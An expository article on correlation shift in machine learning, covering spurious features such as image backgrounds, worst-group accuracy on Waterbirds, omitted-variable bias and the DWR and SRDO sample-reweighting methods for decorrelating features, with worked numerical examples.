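# Decorrelated features and generalisation under correlation shift

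## What correlation shift is and what it means to decorrelate features

In machine learning, a correlation shift is a change in how properties of the data are correlated. A model learns from examples in which two properties nearly always appear together, then has to make predictions where they no longer do. A common example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows, most of which also show grass. If it has learned to detect grass, it gets most of them right but fails on a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on such pictures. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for two seaside photographs of cows its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a systematic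 relationship between an object and its background as an opportunity for a shortcut.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the problem into a benchmark called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set 95% of the birds match their background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the test set only half do. Label and background together define four groups, and a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst is called its worst-group accuracy. The smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 pictures. A standard image network of 2019 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found the same weakness in a newer model, CLIP, which is widely used and learns from images paired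 with text. A plain linear classifier trained on CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6%. When every training bird matched its background, the figure fell to 24.5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Evidence from natural photographs is harder to interpret. The CounterAnimal collection contrasts animals in common settings (polar bears on ice) with the same animals in unusual ones (polar bears on grass), and CLIP models do worse on the unusual ones. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remains when the background is removed, so the background cannot fully explain it.

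One proposed remedy is to break up the association, so that the model learns from features that are barely correlated. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Decorr* that "models trained on datasets with uncorrelated features generally perform well against correlation shifts", and build an algorithm on that observation. How far the claim holds depends partly on the meaning of "uncorrelated", which is a weaker condition than it sounds, and partly on how the features are decorrelated, since at least five different operations are called decorrelation.

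### Features, correlation and independence

A feature is any number that describes an example. It may be a column in a table, such as age or temperature, or a value that a neural network computes from an image. All the values a network computes at a given layer form its representation of the image at that layer. We write the features as $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ and the target we want to predict as $Y$.

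The covariance of two features is $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = E[(X_j - \mu_j)(X_k - \mu_k)]$, where $E$ means the average and $\mu_j$ is the average of $X_j$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the covariances of all pairs of features, with the variances on its diagonal. The features are uncorrelated when every off-diagonal entry is zero. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the data along a particular set of perpendicular directions. For example, if two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1.8 (along the direction in which they rise together) and 0.2 (along the direction in which they differ).

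Independence is a stronger condition. Two features are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate ones, $P(X_j, X_k) = P(X_j)P(X_k)$, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. A small example separates the two ideas:

- Let $A$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $B = A^2$.
- Then $E[AB] = E[A^3] = 0 = E[A]\,E[B]$, so the correlation is zero, although $A$ determines $B$ completely.

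Correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship, so uncorrelated features can still be dependent. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, use moments to express the difference between zero correlation and independence. Independence requires $E[X_j^a X_k^b] = E[X_j^a]\,E[X_k^b]$ for all whole-number powers $a$ and $b$, whereas zero correlation requires it only for $a = b = 1$. In the example above, the equation fails at $a = 2$, $b = 1$, where the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 4/9. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that matching every moment is infeasible in practice. They remove the first-order correlations and leave the analyst to add higher powers.

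### Core features, spurious features and ordinary training

A core feature keeps the same relation to the target in every environment under consideration, where an environment is one source of data, such as a hospital, a year or a camera location. A spurious feature predicts the target in training through a relation that may change at test time. In Waterbirds the shape of the bird is core and the background spurious. Kuang and colleagues write the features as $X = (S, V)$, with $S$ for the stable ones and $V$ for the unstable ones, and assume that in every environment

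$$E(Y \mid S, V) = E(Y \mid S) = f(S).$$

For anyone who already knows $S$, then, $V$ adds nothing to the expected value of $Y$.

Training data from a single environment are not enough to determine which features are spurious. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits with an added noise pattern. At test time, the experimenters flip either the noise or the digit relative to the label, and whichever they flip is the spurious feature. Identifying it from the training data therefore requires knowing or assuming what will change later.

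The default way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks from a class of models the model $h$ with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples. With $L$ for the loss on a single example, that average is

$$R(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Because this is an average, large groups weigh more than small ones. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives this as the reason ERM can do well overall but badly on minority groups.

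Least squares is the special case with a linear prediction $x^\top\beta$ and squared error as the loss. With centred data and an invertible $\Sigma$, its solution is $\beta = \Sigma^{-1}c$, where $c$ is the vector of covariances between each feature and $Y$. If the features are uncorrelated, each coefficient can be computed separately as $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. If they are correlated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is not diagonal, and the coefficient on the background also depends on how the background correlates with the shape of the bird.

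### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Test data can differ from training data in many ways, and only some of them have to do with correlation. The most explicit division comes from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, a study of out-of-distribution generalisation, that is, of performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. They begin with a causal picture in which one set of features, $\mathcal{Z}_1$, determines the label and the remaining features, $\mathcal{Z}_2$, do not. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and test environments. Ye and colleagues assume that both environments have the same proportions of labels and the same rule for assigning a label to an input. They then sort the values of the non-causal features by whether both environments contain them:

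$$\mathcal{S} = \{z \in \mathcal{Z}_2 : p(z)\,q(z) = 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \{z \in \mathcal{Z}_2 : p(z)\,q(z) \neq 0\}.$$

Diversity shift is a matter of $\mathcal{S}$ (which has nothing to do with the stable features $S$ above), and correlation shift a matter of $\mathcal{T}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

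The first formula adds up the probability of feature values that occur in only one environment. The second measures how much the label probabilities given a feature value differ between the environments, for values that occur in both. Its square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

We can calculate the correlation shift in Waterbirds if we let $z$ be the background and assume equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. Water and land backgrounds then each have probability 1/2 in both the training and test data. Given a water background, the probability of a waterbird is 0.95 in training and 0.5 in testing, and the probability of a landbird is 0.05 in training and 0.5 in testing. The absolute differences sum to 0.9, and the same is true for a land background. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9) =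 0.45, and the diversity shift is zero. If a fifth of the test pictures showed birds on snow, which appears in no training picture, the snow would add ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to the diversity shift.

Ye and colleagues estimate correlation shift and diversity shift from data, because real features do not come with labels such as "background". They train a network to predict which environment an example comes from, then compare the densities of its learned features. They tested the estimates on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. When they changed the parameter controlling this correlation from 0.1 in training to 0.9 at test time, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the diversity shift was 0. When they kept the parameter the same and coloured the test digits blue, the estimated correlation shift was 0 and the diversity shift was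 0.93.

A correlation shift is harder to picture in tables of numbers. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a target $Y = \cos(X)$ and an extra column $C$. The training set contains only rows where $C$ equals $Y$, while in the test set each value of $C$ occurs with many values of $Y$. A model can fit the training set perfectly by copying $C$, without learning the cosine.

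### How this differs from covariate shift

Much of the work on decorrelation does not speak of correlation shift at all. It assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes and the distribution of the target given the inputs stays fixed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, write this as

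$$P^{\mathrm{te}}(X, Y) = P^{\mathrm{te}}(X)\,P^{\mathrm{tr}}(Y \mid X).$$

At first sight this contradicts the definition of correlation shift, in which the probability of the label given a feature does change. The two are compatible because they condition on different things. Covariate shift holds $Y$ fixed given all the inputs together, while correlation shift concerns $Y$ given the spurious feature alone. Suppose that $Y$ depends on $S$ only, in the same way everywhere. Then in environment $e$

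$$P_e(Y \mid V) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid S = s)\,P_e(S = s \mid V).$$

The first factor never changes. When the correlation between core and spurious features changes, the second factor changes too, which changes the left side. For example, suppose the label agrees with the bird's shape 90% of the time whatever the background, the two shapes are equally common, and shape and background match in 95% of training pictures and 50% of test pictures.

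| Probability of the label "waterbird", given | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| waterbird shape and water background | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| waterbird shape and land background | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| water background alone | 0.86 | 0.50 |

This change does not hurt a model that conditions on both features correctly, but a model that relies on the background becomes much less accurate.

Papers differ in how they use these terms. In defining covariate shift, Xu and colleagues also require the test distribution to have the same support as the training distribution, meaning that the same inputs are possible in both. This rules out diversity shift as OoD-Bench defines it, so their covariate shift can only change how often familiar values occur and how they relate to each other. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and place correlation shift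 in a separate category, latent shift.

Some correlation shifts are not covariate shifts. In the version of Colored MNIST that Liao and colleagues use, the label agrees with the digit's class (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) 90% of the time. The colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the test environment. When digit and colour indicate the same label, that label is correct about 99% of the time in the training environment and 50% of the time in the test environment. The distribution of the label given all the inputs therefore differs between the two environments, which violates the covariate-shift assumption that Liao and colleagues adopt.

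### Five operations called decorrelation

Some methods reduce correlations among features by changing which examples count, others by changing the numbers that describe each example, and others by discarding information.

| Operation | Training distribution | Coordinates | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting examples | changes | unchanged | unchanged for each example |
| Selecting a subset | changes | unchanged | loses the examples left out |
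| Dropping features | unchanged for the remaining features | fewer | loses whatever only the dropped features carried |
| Transforming coordinates | same examples, same weights | change | unchanged if the transformation is invertible |
| Penalising a learned representation | same examples, same weights | change during training | may shrink |

Reweighting gives each training example a weight $w(X)$ that depends on its features and averages 1. The model then trains on the distribution $\tilde{P}_w(X, Y) = w(X)\,P^{\mathrm{tr}}(X, Y)$, in the notation of Xu and colleagues. Because the weight does not depend on $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same, so reweighting is in effect a deliberate covariate shift. In the balanced version of Waterbirds, shape and background would become independent if each bird that matches its background had a weight of about 0.53 and each that does not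 had a weight of 10. If every bird matched, no weights could make shape and background independent, because there would be no mismatched birds to weight up. Independence weighting is designed to achieve full statistical independence, whereas Kuang and colleagues choose weights to achieve zero correlation.

Selecting a subset amounts to giving each example a weight of 0 or 1. The Decorr algorithm searches for a subset whose correlation matrix is close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remaining examples become further environments for a second method, which searches for a predictor that works in all the environments.

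Dropping features is the crudest of the five. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) compares a full model, which uses the core features $z$ and a spurious feature $s$, with a core model that uses only $z$. A change in $s$ cannot affect the core model's predictions, because $s$ is not one of its inputs. Dropping a feature requires knowing which one is spurious, and a high correlation between two features doesn't show which one to drop.

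Transforming the coordinates changes the numbers that describe the examples but not the examples themselves. The main method is whitening, a linear transformation that gives the features zero correlation and equal variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that standardisation, which only rescales each feature to unit variance, leaves the correlations in place. After whitening, bird and background still occur together in the same photographs, but the axes are different, and each new axis is usually a blend of the old features.

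A deep network learns its features during training, so a penalty on the training loss can change them. A simple penalty adds a term such as $\lambda\sum_{j \neq k} r_{jk}^2$ to the ERM loss, where $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between two entries of the representation and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The network can lower this term by rearranging the information it encodes or by discarding some of it, and the penalty does not specify which. Other penalties on representations are more selective. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits the worst-group error of a linear classifier into a spurious term and a core term, and aims to suppress the first and strengthen the second. This requires some way to tell the two apart, which a penalty on all correlations does not need.

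Some methods combine these steps. Liao and colleagues run images through a trained network, use the resulting features to sort the images into low-correlation subsets, and then train the final model on the raw images. They reduce correlations in a learned representation, but they do so by sorting examples, and the final model can learn other features.

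## The case for decorrelation: an imperfect model borrows from correlated features

The main argument for decorrelation comes from Kun Kuang, Zheyan Shen, Peng Cui, Susan Athey and others. Most models are too simple. A linear model, for example, cannot represent every way in which the core features affect the target. Least squares partly compensates by using any other feature correlated with what is missing. If that feature is spurious, the model depends on a relation that may change, and its predictions will get worse when it does. Without the correlation in the training data, the spurious feature could not have served as a substitute.

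The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers often have to estimate a treatment's effect from data in which treated and untreated people differ in other ways. Suppose the treated patients are older on average. Covariate balancing gives more weight to young treated patients and old untreated ones until both groups have the same ages, so that age can no longer explain a difference in outcomes. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) apply this to prediction in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*. They treat each feature as the "treatment" in turn and look for a single set of weights that balances the remaining features each time. They balance every feature because they do not assume that anyone knows which ones are core.

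In that first version, the model is too simple because it leaves out features. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, will drop some core features if there are many of them and not much data. The coefficients on the features it keeps then depend on how those features covary with the dropped ones. We will work through the version in which Kuang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, assume instead that the model includes all the core features but omits nonlinear terms.

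### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that the true relation is

$$Y = S^\top\beta_S + g(S) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g(S)$ contains everything nonlinear, such as the product of two core features, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the features. The spurious features $V$ do not appear, so their true coefficients are zero. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a linear model in $S$ and $V$. The model then includes $V$, which it does not need, and lacks $g(S)$, which it does.

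To see what least squares does, take one core feature and one spurious feature, both centred and with variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Least squares chooses the coefficients $b_S$ and $b_V$ that leave the residual uncorrelated with both features. This gives two equations:

$$b_S + \rho\, b_V = \beta_S + \mathrm{Cov}(S, g),$$

$$\rho\, b_S + b_V = \rho\,\beta_S + \mathrm{Cov}(V, g).$$

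Subtracting $\rho$ times the first from the second, we get

$$b_V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V, g) - \rho\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, g)}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The right-hand side is usually nonzero, even though the true coefficient is zero. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, where the coefficient on an included variable absorbs part of the effect of a missing one.

There seem to be two ways for $V$ to get a coefficient. It may be correlated with $g(S)$ directly. Or $g(S)$ may be correlated with $S$, which pulls the coefficient on $S$ away from $\beta_S$, and then $V$ partly compensates because it is correlated with $S$. But the second is a matter of bookkeeping. We are free to define $\beta_S$ as the slope of the best straight line for predicting $Y$ from $S$ alone, and $g$ as whatever that line misses. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(S, g) = 0$ and

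$$b_V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V, g)}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The bias therefore depends on whether $V$ is correlated with the part of the truth that a linear function of $S$ cannot capture. Kuang and colleagues write that the estimate will be biased if $V$ is correlated with $g(S)$ or with $S$, which is a little too strong, since a correlation with $S$ alone does not create bias. Correlation with $S$ does make an existing bias worse. At $\rho = 0.9$ the denominator is 0.19, which multiplies a given covariance with $g$ by more than five.

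Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that this bias improves predictions as long as the relation between $V$ and $g(S)$ holds. They still want to remove it because the test data may look quite different from the training data.

Spurious features are only one cause of unstable coefficients. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that the slopes of a misspecified regression depend on the distribution of the features, so two studies of the same relation can report different slopes because they sampled different populations. Suppose we fit a straight line to $Y = S^2$. The slope is 1 if $S$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. With only one feature, there is nothing to decorrelate. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines the optimal coefficients of a linear model as those with the lowest error on the target distribution, so they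 can differ between targets when the model is wrong. Decorrelation can at most address the instability that comes from relations between features.

### How collinearity magnifies a small error

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, make a related argument that does not divide the features into core and spurious. They write

$$y = x^\top\bar\beta + \bar\beta_0 + b(x) + \varepsilon,$$

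where $b(x)$ is the misspecification. It can be any function of the features as long as it never exceeds $\delta$ in size. They assume that the linear part is stable and that $b(x)$ may not be. If we knew $\bar\beta$ and $\bar\beta_0$ exactly, our predictions would never be off by more than $\delta$, apart from noise, whatever the test distribution. So the question is how far from $\bar\beta$ least squares can end up.

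Let $u$ be the difference between the least-squares coefficients and $\bar\beta$, leaving the intercept aside. With unlimited data, least squares chooses $u$ so that $u^\top x$ fits $b(x)$ as closely as possible. The fitted values of a least-squares regression never have a larger variance than the thing they are fitted to, and the variance of $b(x)$ is at most $\delta^2$. Therefore

$$u^\top \Sigma\, u \le \delta^2.$$

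Now let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary least. Then $u^\top\Sigma u$ is at least $\gamma^2\lVert u\rVert^2$, and it follows that

$$\lVert u \rVert \le \frac{\delta}{\gamma}.$$

With the intercept included, Shen and colleagues arrive at $2\delta/\gamma + \delta$.

The bound is large when $\gamma$ is small, and $\gamma$ is small when features are collinear (one is nearly a linear function of the others). For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho > 0$, $\gamma^2 = 1 - \rho$. Raising the coefficient on $x_1$ by 1 and lowering the coefficient on $x_2$ by 1 changes every prediction by $x_1 - x_2$, which has variance $2(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.99$ this variance is 0.02, so the change makes almost no difference on the training data, and a slight misspecification is enough to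 cause it. If the correlation is zero at test time, the variance is 2, a hundred times as large.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be jointly normal with correlation 0.99, and let $b(x)$ be 0.1 when $x_1 > x_2$ and −0.1 otherwise. Then $\delta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.1$, and the bound is 1. Least squares moves the two coefficients by about +0.56 and −0.56, a total distance of 0.80, which is fairly close to the bound. On training data, these errors nearly cancel and typically change a prediction by 0.08. On test data with uncorrelated features, they typically change it by 0.80, eight times the size of the misspecification.

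Collecting more data from the training distribution does not remove this bias. It reduces the random error in the coefficients, but the derivation above already assumed an infinite sample. The bias comes from the covariance between $b(x)$ and the features under the training distribution, which does not depend on the sample size.

Shen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with ten features in correlated pairs. When the correlation within each pair was 0.9, the summed absolute error of the least-squares coefficients was 3.24 with 500 examples, 3.18 with 2,000 and 3.17 with 10,000. The theory predicts this, but the simulation is an odd test of it because the $b(x)$ they used is a linear function of the features. A linear model can represent that function exactly, and it counts as an error only because they defined $\bar\beta$ to exclude it.

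### A worked example

Both arguments are easier to judge with numbers. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$Y = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2.$$

The spurious feature $V$ is also 1 or −1. In the training data it equals $S_1S_2$ in 90% of cases, chosen at random, and $-S_1S_2$ in the other 10%. A linear model in $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ has no product term, so it omits $g(S) = S_1S_2$.

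The covariance between $V$ and $S_1S_2$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The covariance between $V$ and $S_1$ is zero, because $V$ follows the product, and the product is as likely to be 1 as −1 whatever the value of $S_1$. The same goes for $V$ and $S_2$. Least squares therefore gives

$$\hat Y = S_1 + S_2 + 0.8\,V.$$

The error is $S_1S_2 - 0.8V$. When $V$ agrees with the product, the error is 0.2 in size and its square is 0.04. When $V$ disagrees, the error is 1.8 and its square is 3.24. If the two agree in a fraction $q$ of the test cases, the average squared error is

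$$0.04\,q + 3.24\,(1 - q) = 3.24 - 3.2\,q.$$

Now reweight the training data so that all three features are independent. A weight of 5/9 for each example in which $V$ agrees with the product, and 5 for each in which it does not, achieves this. In the weighted data $V$ has no relation to $S_1S_2$, so its coefficient is 0 and the prediction is $S_1 + S_2$. The squared error is then always 1, because the model simply misses the product term. (Large weights on a few examples also make the estimates less precise, which does not show up here because we are assuming unlimited data.)

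| $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in | Squared error, ordinary least squares | Squared error, independence weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases (as in training) | 0.36 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 1 |

Ordinary training gives a lower error as long as the agreement stays above 70%, so the agreement would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points before weighting helped. But the weighted model has a much lower worst-case error. If $V$ has coefficient $c$ and the agreement could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst possible squared error is $(1 + |c|)^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0$. Decorrelation therefore makes sense here for someone who has no idea what the test data will look like, or who cares most about the worst case. Ordinary training is the better choice for someone with good reason to expect only a moderate shift.

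Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where a spurious feature was positively related to the target in the training data. Ordinary least squares did better on test data with a similar relation, and their weighted regression did much better on test data where the relation was reversed. In one typical setting, weighting reduced the average root mean squared error over all the test environments from 0.514 to 0.473, and the standard deviation of the error across environments from 0.090 to 0.012. The improvement in the average depends on the choice of test environments. Theirs included reversed relations over as wide a range as preserved ones, and fewer reversals would have favoured ordinary least squares more.

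### Why zero correlation is not enough

The first version of Decorr, from November 2022, has a simpler argument for decorrelation. Liao and colleagues point out that when a feature in a linear regression is uncorrelated with the others, its coefficient depends only on that feature and the target. They conclude that the coefficient is correct.

The premise is true, as the least-squares formula for uncorrelated features shows, but the conclusion does not follow. In the example above, every pair of features is uncorrelated, so the coefficient on $V$ depends only on $V$ and $Y$, as the argument requires. Yet the coefficient is 0.8 when it should be 0, because the target contains $S_1S_2$ and $V$ is correlated with that product.

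The argument does hold if the truth is linear in the features. In that case, $\mathrm{Cov}(V, Y)$ is a weighted sum of the covariances between $V$ and the core features, which are all zero. But the linear model is then correctly specified, so least squares with enough data would have given $V$ a coefficient of zero even with correlated features.

The Decorr algorithm can't help in this example, because the correlation matrix of the three features is already the identity matrix. The loss that Kuang and colleagues minimise is also zero before any reweighting. Adding higher powers of the features wouldn't help either, because each pair of features is fully independent. The dependence involves all three features together. The average of $S_1S_2V$ is 0.8, but it would be 0 if the features were independent.

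The proposition behind the method assumes that all the features are jointly independent, whereas the loss function only targets pairs of features. Under joint independence, $V$ cannot be correlated with any function of $S$. An analyst could bring the practice closer to the theory by also decorrelating $V$ from the product $S_1S_2$. But an analyst who thought of this could also include the product in the regression, and then $V$ would get no weight and the error would be zero.

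Shen and colleagues' bound has a similar limitation. In our example $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so $\gamma = 1$. This is the largest value possible for features with variance 1, so by this measure the data are as good as they can be. But the omitted term has size $\delta = 1$, so the bound still allows an error of up to 1 in the coefficients, and the actual error is 0.8. The bound shows that collinearity can magnify a misspecification, but it doesn't guarantee that the misspecification is harmless once the collinearity is gone. Shen and colleagues only aim for an error proportional to $\delta$. Their algorithm goes further than their bound, because it is designed to approximate data in which every column has been shuffled separately, which makes the features independent.

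A result from econometrics makes the role of independence explicit. Choi (2025), in *On the role of the design phase in a linear regression*, studies the estimated effect of a treatment that people either receive or do not. Choi proves that the bias is a sum of products, where one factor measures misspecification and the other measures how differently the remaining features are distributed in the two groups. If we let $V = 1$ and $V = -1$ be the groups, the bias in our example is

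$$\sum_{s}\,\bigl[f(s) - \ell(s)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(s \mid V = 1) - P(s \mid V = -1)\bigr],$$

where $s$ runs over the four combinations of $S_1$ and $S_2$, $f(s)$ is the true value of $Y$, and $\ell(s)$ is the fitted value at $V = -1$. For each of the two combinations with $S_1 = S_2$, the first factor is 1.8 and the second is 0.4. For each of the other two they are −0.2 and −0.4. The sum is 2 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.6, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when $V$ goes from −1 to 1. The true change is zero.

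The bias is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, so a perfect model or perfectly balanced data is enough to remove it. Otherwise, Choi bounds the bias by the product of an overall measure of misspecification and an overall measure of imbalance. A researcher can calculate the imbalance from the features alone, and so can reduce it without knowing how the model is wrong. This is probably the best general justification for decorrelating. But the balance has to hold for the joint distribution of the other features. In our example, $S_1$ and $S_2$ each have the same distribution in both groups, but their joint distribution differs.

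It is hard to tell from the published simulations how much this matters in practice, because their results conflict. In the 2024 revision of Decorr, Liao and colleagues simulate data in which the model omits the term $S_1S_2S_3$. Least squares gave the spurious features coefficients with an average size of 0.68 on the whole training set and 0.64 on the low-correlation subset. With $e^{S_1S_2S_3}$ as the omitted term, the figures were 0.77 and 0.78. So low correlation by itself barely changed the coefficients. They became much smaller, 0.30 and 0.39 in the two cases, only after the second step of the method, which applies invariant risk minimisation with the subsets as environments.

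Kuang and colleagues had more success on data of the same kind, though with a weaker selection bias. Their weights reduced the error in the coefficients on the spurious features from 0.332 to 0.077. They report that the weights also lowered the correlation between $V$ and the omitted term, although their loss function does not require this. This may be because weights can decorrelate the features more thoroughly than Decorr's subset does, but neither paper tests that explanation. The example above shows that this side effect is not guaranteed.

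### When a correlated feature gets no weight

Just as uncorrelated features can get the wrong coefficient, highly correlated ones can get the right one. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, derives an exact formula for a regression coefficient when the truth is nonlinear. It has two parts, a weighted average of the feature's real effects and a bias. For a spurious feature the real effects are zero, so only the bias is left:

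$$b_V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \Delta(S))}{E[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta(S))}, \qquad \Delta(S) = E[V \mid S] - (\text{best linear prediction of } V \text{ from } S).$$

The term $\Delta(S)$ measures how nonlinearly $V$ depends on the core features. In our example, the average of $V$ given $S$ is $0.8\,S_1S_2$ and the best linear prediction is 0, so $\Delta(S) = 0.8\,S_1S_2$. The numerator is 0.8 and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the ratio is again 0.8.

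If $V$ depends on $S$ only linearly, then $\Delta(S) = 0$ and $V$ gets no weight, however strong the correlation and however badly the model is misspecified. This is the case when the features are jointly normal, because the average of one given the others is then linear. Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, prove the corresponding result for any number of features. If the features are jointly normal and none is an exact linear function of the others, the true function depends on every variable that has a nonzero coefficient in the best linear fit.

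This also limits what we can conclude from Shen and colleagues' bound. In the earlier case with a correlation of 0.99, the coefficients were badly wrong because the misspecification $b(x)$ depended on both features. If $x_2$ had been spurious, $b(x)$ could have depended only on $x_1$, and the coefficient of $x_2$ would have been exactly zero.

Many real features are not normal, such as a background that is either land or water, but the result still matters for interpreting the simulations. Kuang and colleagues start from normally distributed variables, and in one of their settings $V$ is a linear function of $S$ plus normal noise. At that point least squares would correctly ignore $V$ despite the correlation. The problem appears only in the next step, where they keep or discard each example with a probability that depends on how close one of the spurious features is to $f(S)$, the full stable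 function with its nonlinear term. This selection ties the spurious feature to the nonlinear term, which the linear model leaves out.

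## How reweighting methods work, what they guarantee and what they cost

In those simulations a selection process created the shortcut, and reweighting can undo its effect. If the process discarded most examples of a certain kind, giving the surviving ones extra weight restores the original mix. Analysts rarely know the original mix, so independence weighting instead targets one they can define from the features alone, in which the features are statistically independent. The two standard algorithms are Decorrelated Weighted Regression (DWR), from Kuang and colleagues (2020), and the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), from Shen and colleagues.

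### DWR: weights that cancel the covariances

Suppose we have $n$ examples whose weights $w_i$ average 1. The weighted covariance of two features is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_j, X_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i x_{ij}x_{ik} - \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i x_{ik}\Bigr).$$

DWR squares these covariances, sums them over all pairs of features, and looks for non-negative weights that make the sum small. Kuang and colleagues prove that such weights exist when there is enough data. One solution weights each example by the product of the features' separate densities divided by their joint density, which makes the features fully independent. There are many other solutions because, for example, ten features form only 45 pairs, while a sample of 2,000 examples has 2,000 weights to adjust. To choose among them, Kuang and colleagues also keep the mean squared weight small.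 This favours weights that cancel the covariances and change little else, so the reweighted features can still be far from independent.

The full method finds the weights and the regression coefficients together. It minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2$$

subject to limits on the squared covariances, the size of the coefficients, the mean squared weight and the distance of the average weight from 1. The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and every coefficient at 0. It then alternates between adjusting the weights with the coefficients fixed and adjusting the coefficients with the weights fixed, until the loss stops falling.

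Learning the weights and the regression together has a drawback that Kuang and colleagues do not discuss. The weights multiply the squared errors, so the method can lower its loss by giving less weight to the examples it fits badly, which may be the ones that contradict the shortcut. In the earlier example, $Y = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2$ and $V$ agrees with the product 90% of the time. If we give the other 10% of the examples a weight of zero, every pair of features is still uncorrelated, the mean squared weight is only 1.11, and a linear model with a coefficient of 1 on $V$ fits the weighted data perfectly. Unless one of the limits rules out these weights, they give a lower joint loss than the weights that would remove the shortcut. Later papers mostly avoid this problem by computing the weights from the features first and running the regression afterwards.

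### SRDO: weights from a classifier

Shen and colleagues get their weights by a different route:

1. Build an artificial data set in which each feature of each row is a random draw from that feature's own column. Every feature keeps its distribution, but the relations between features disappear.
2. Train a classifier to tell the artificial rows from the real ones.
3. Give each real row $x$ the weight $w(x) = P(\text{artificial} \mid x)\,/\,P(\text{real} \mid x)$, using the classifier's probabilities.
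4. Divide the weights by their mean, then run an ordinary weighted regression.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds in step 3 are proportional to the density of $x$ in the artificial data divided by its density in the real data. A row gets a large weight if it is rare in the real data but would be common if the features were independent.

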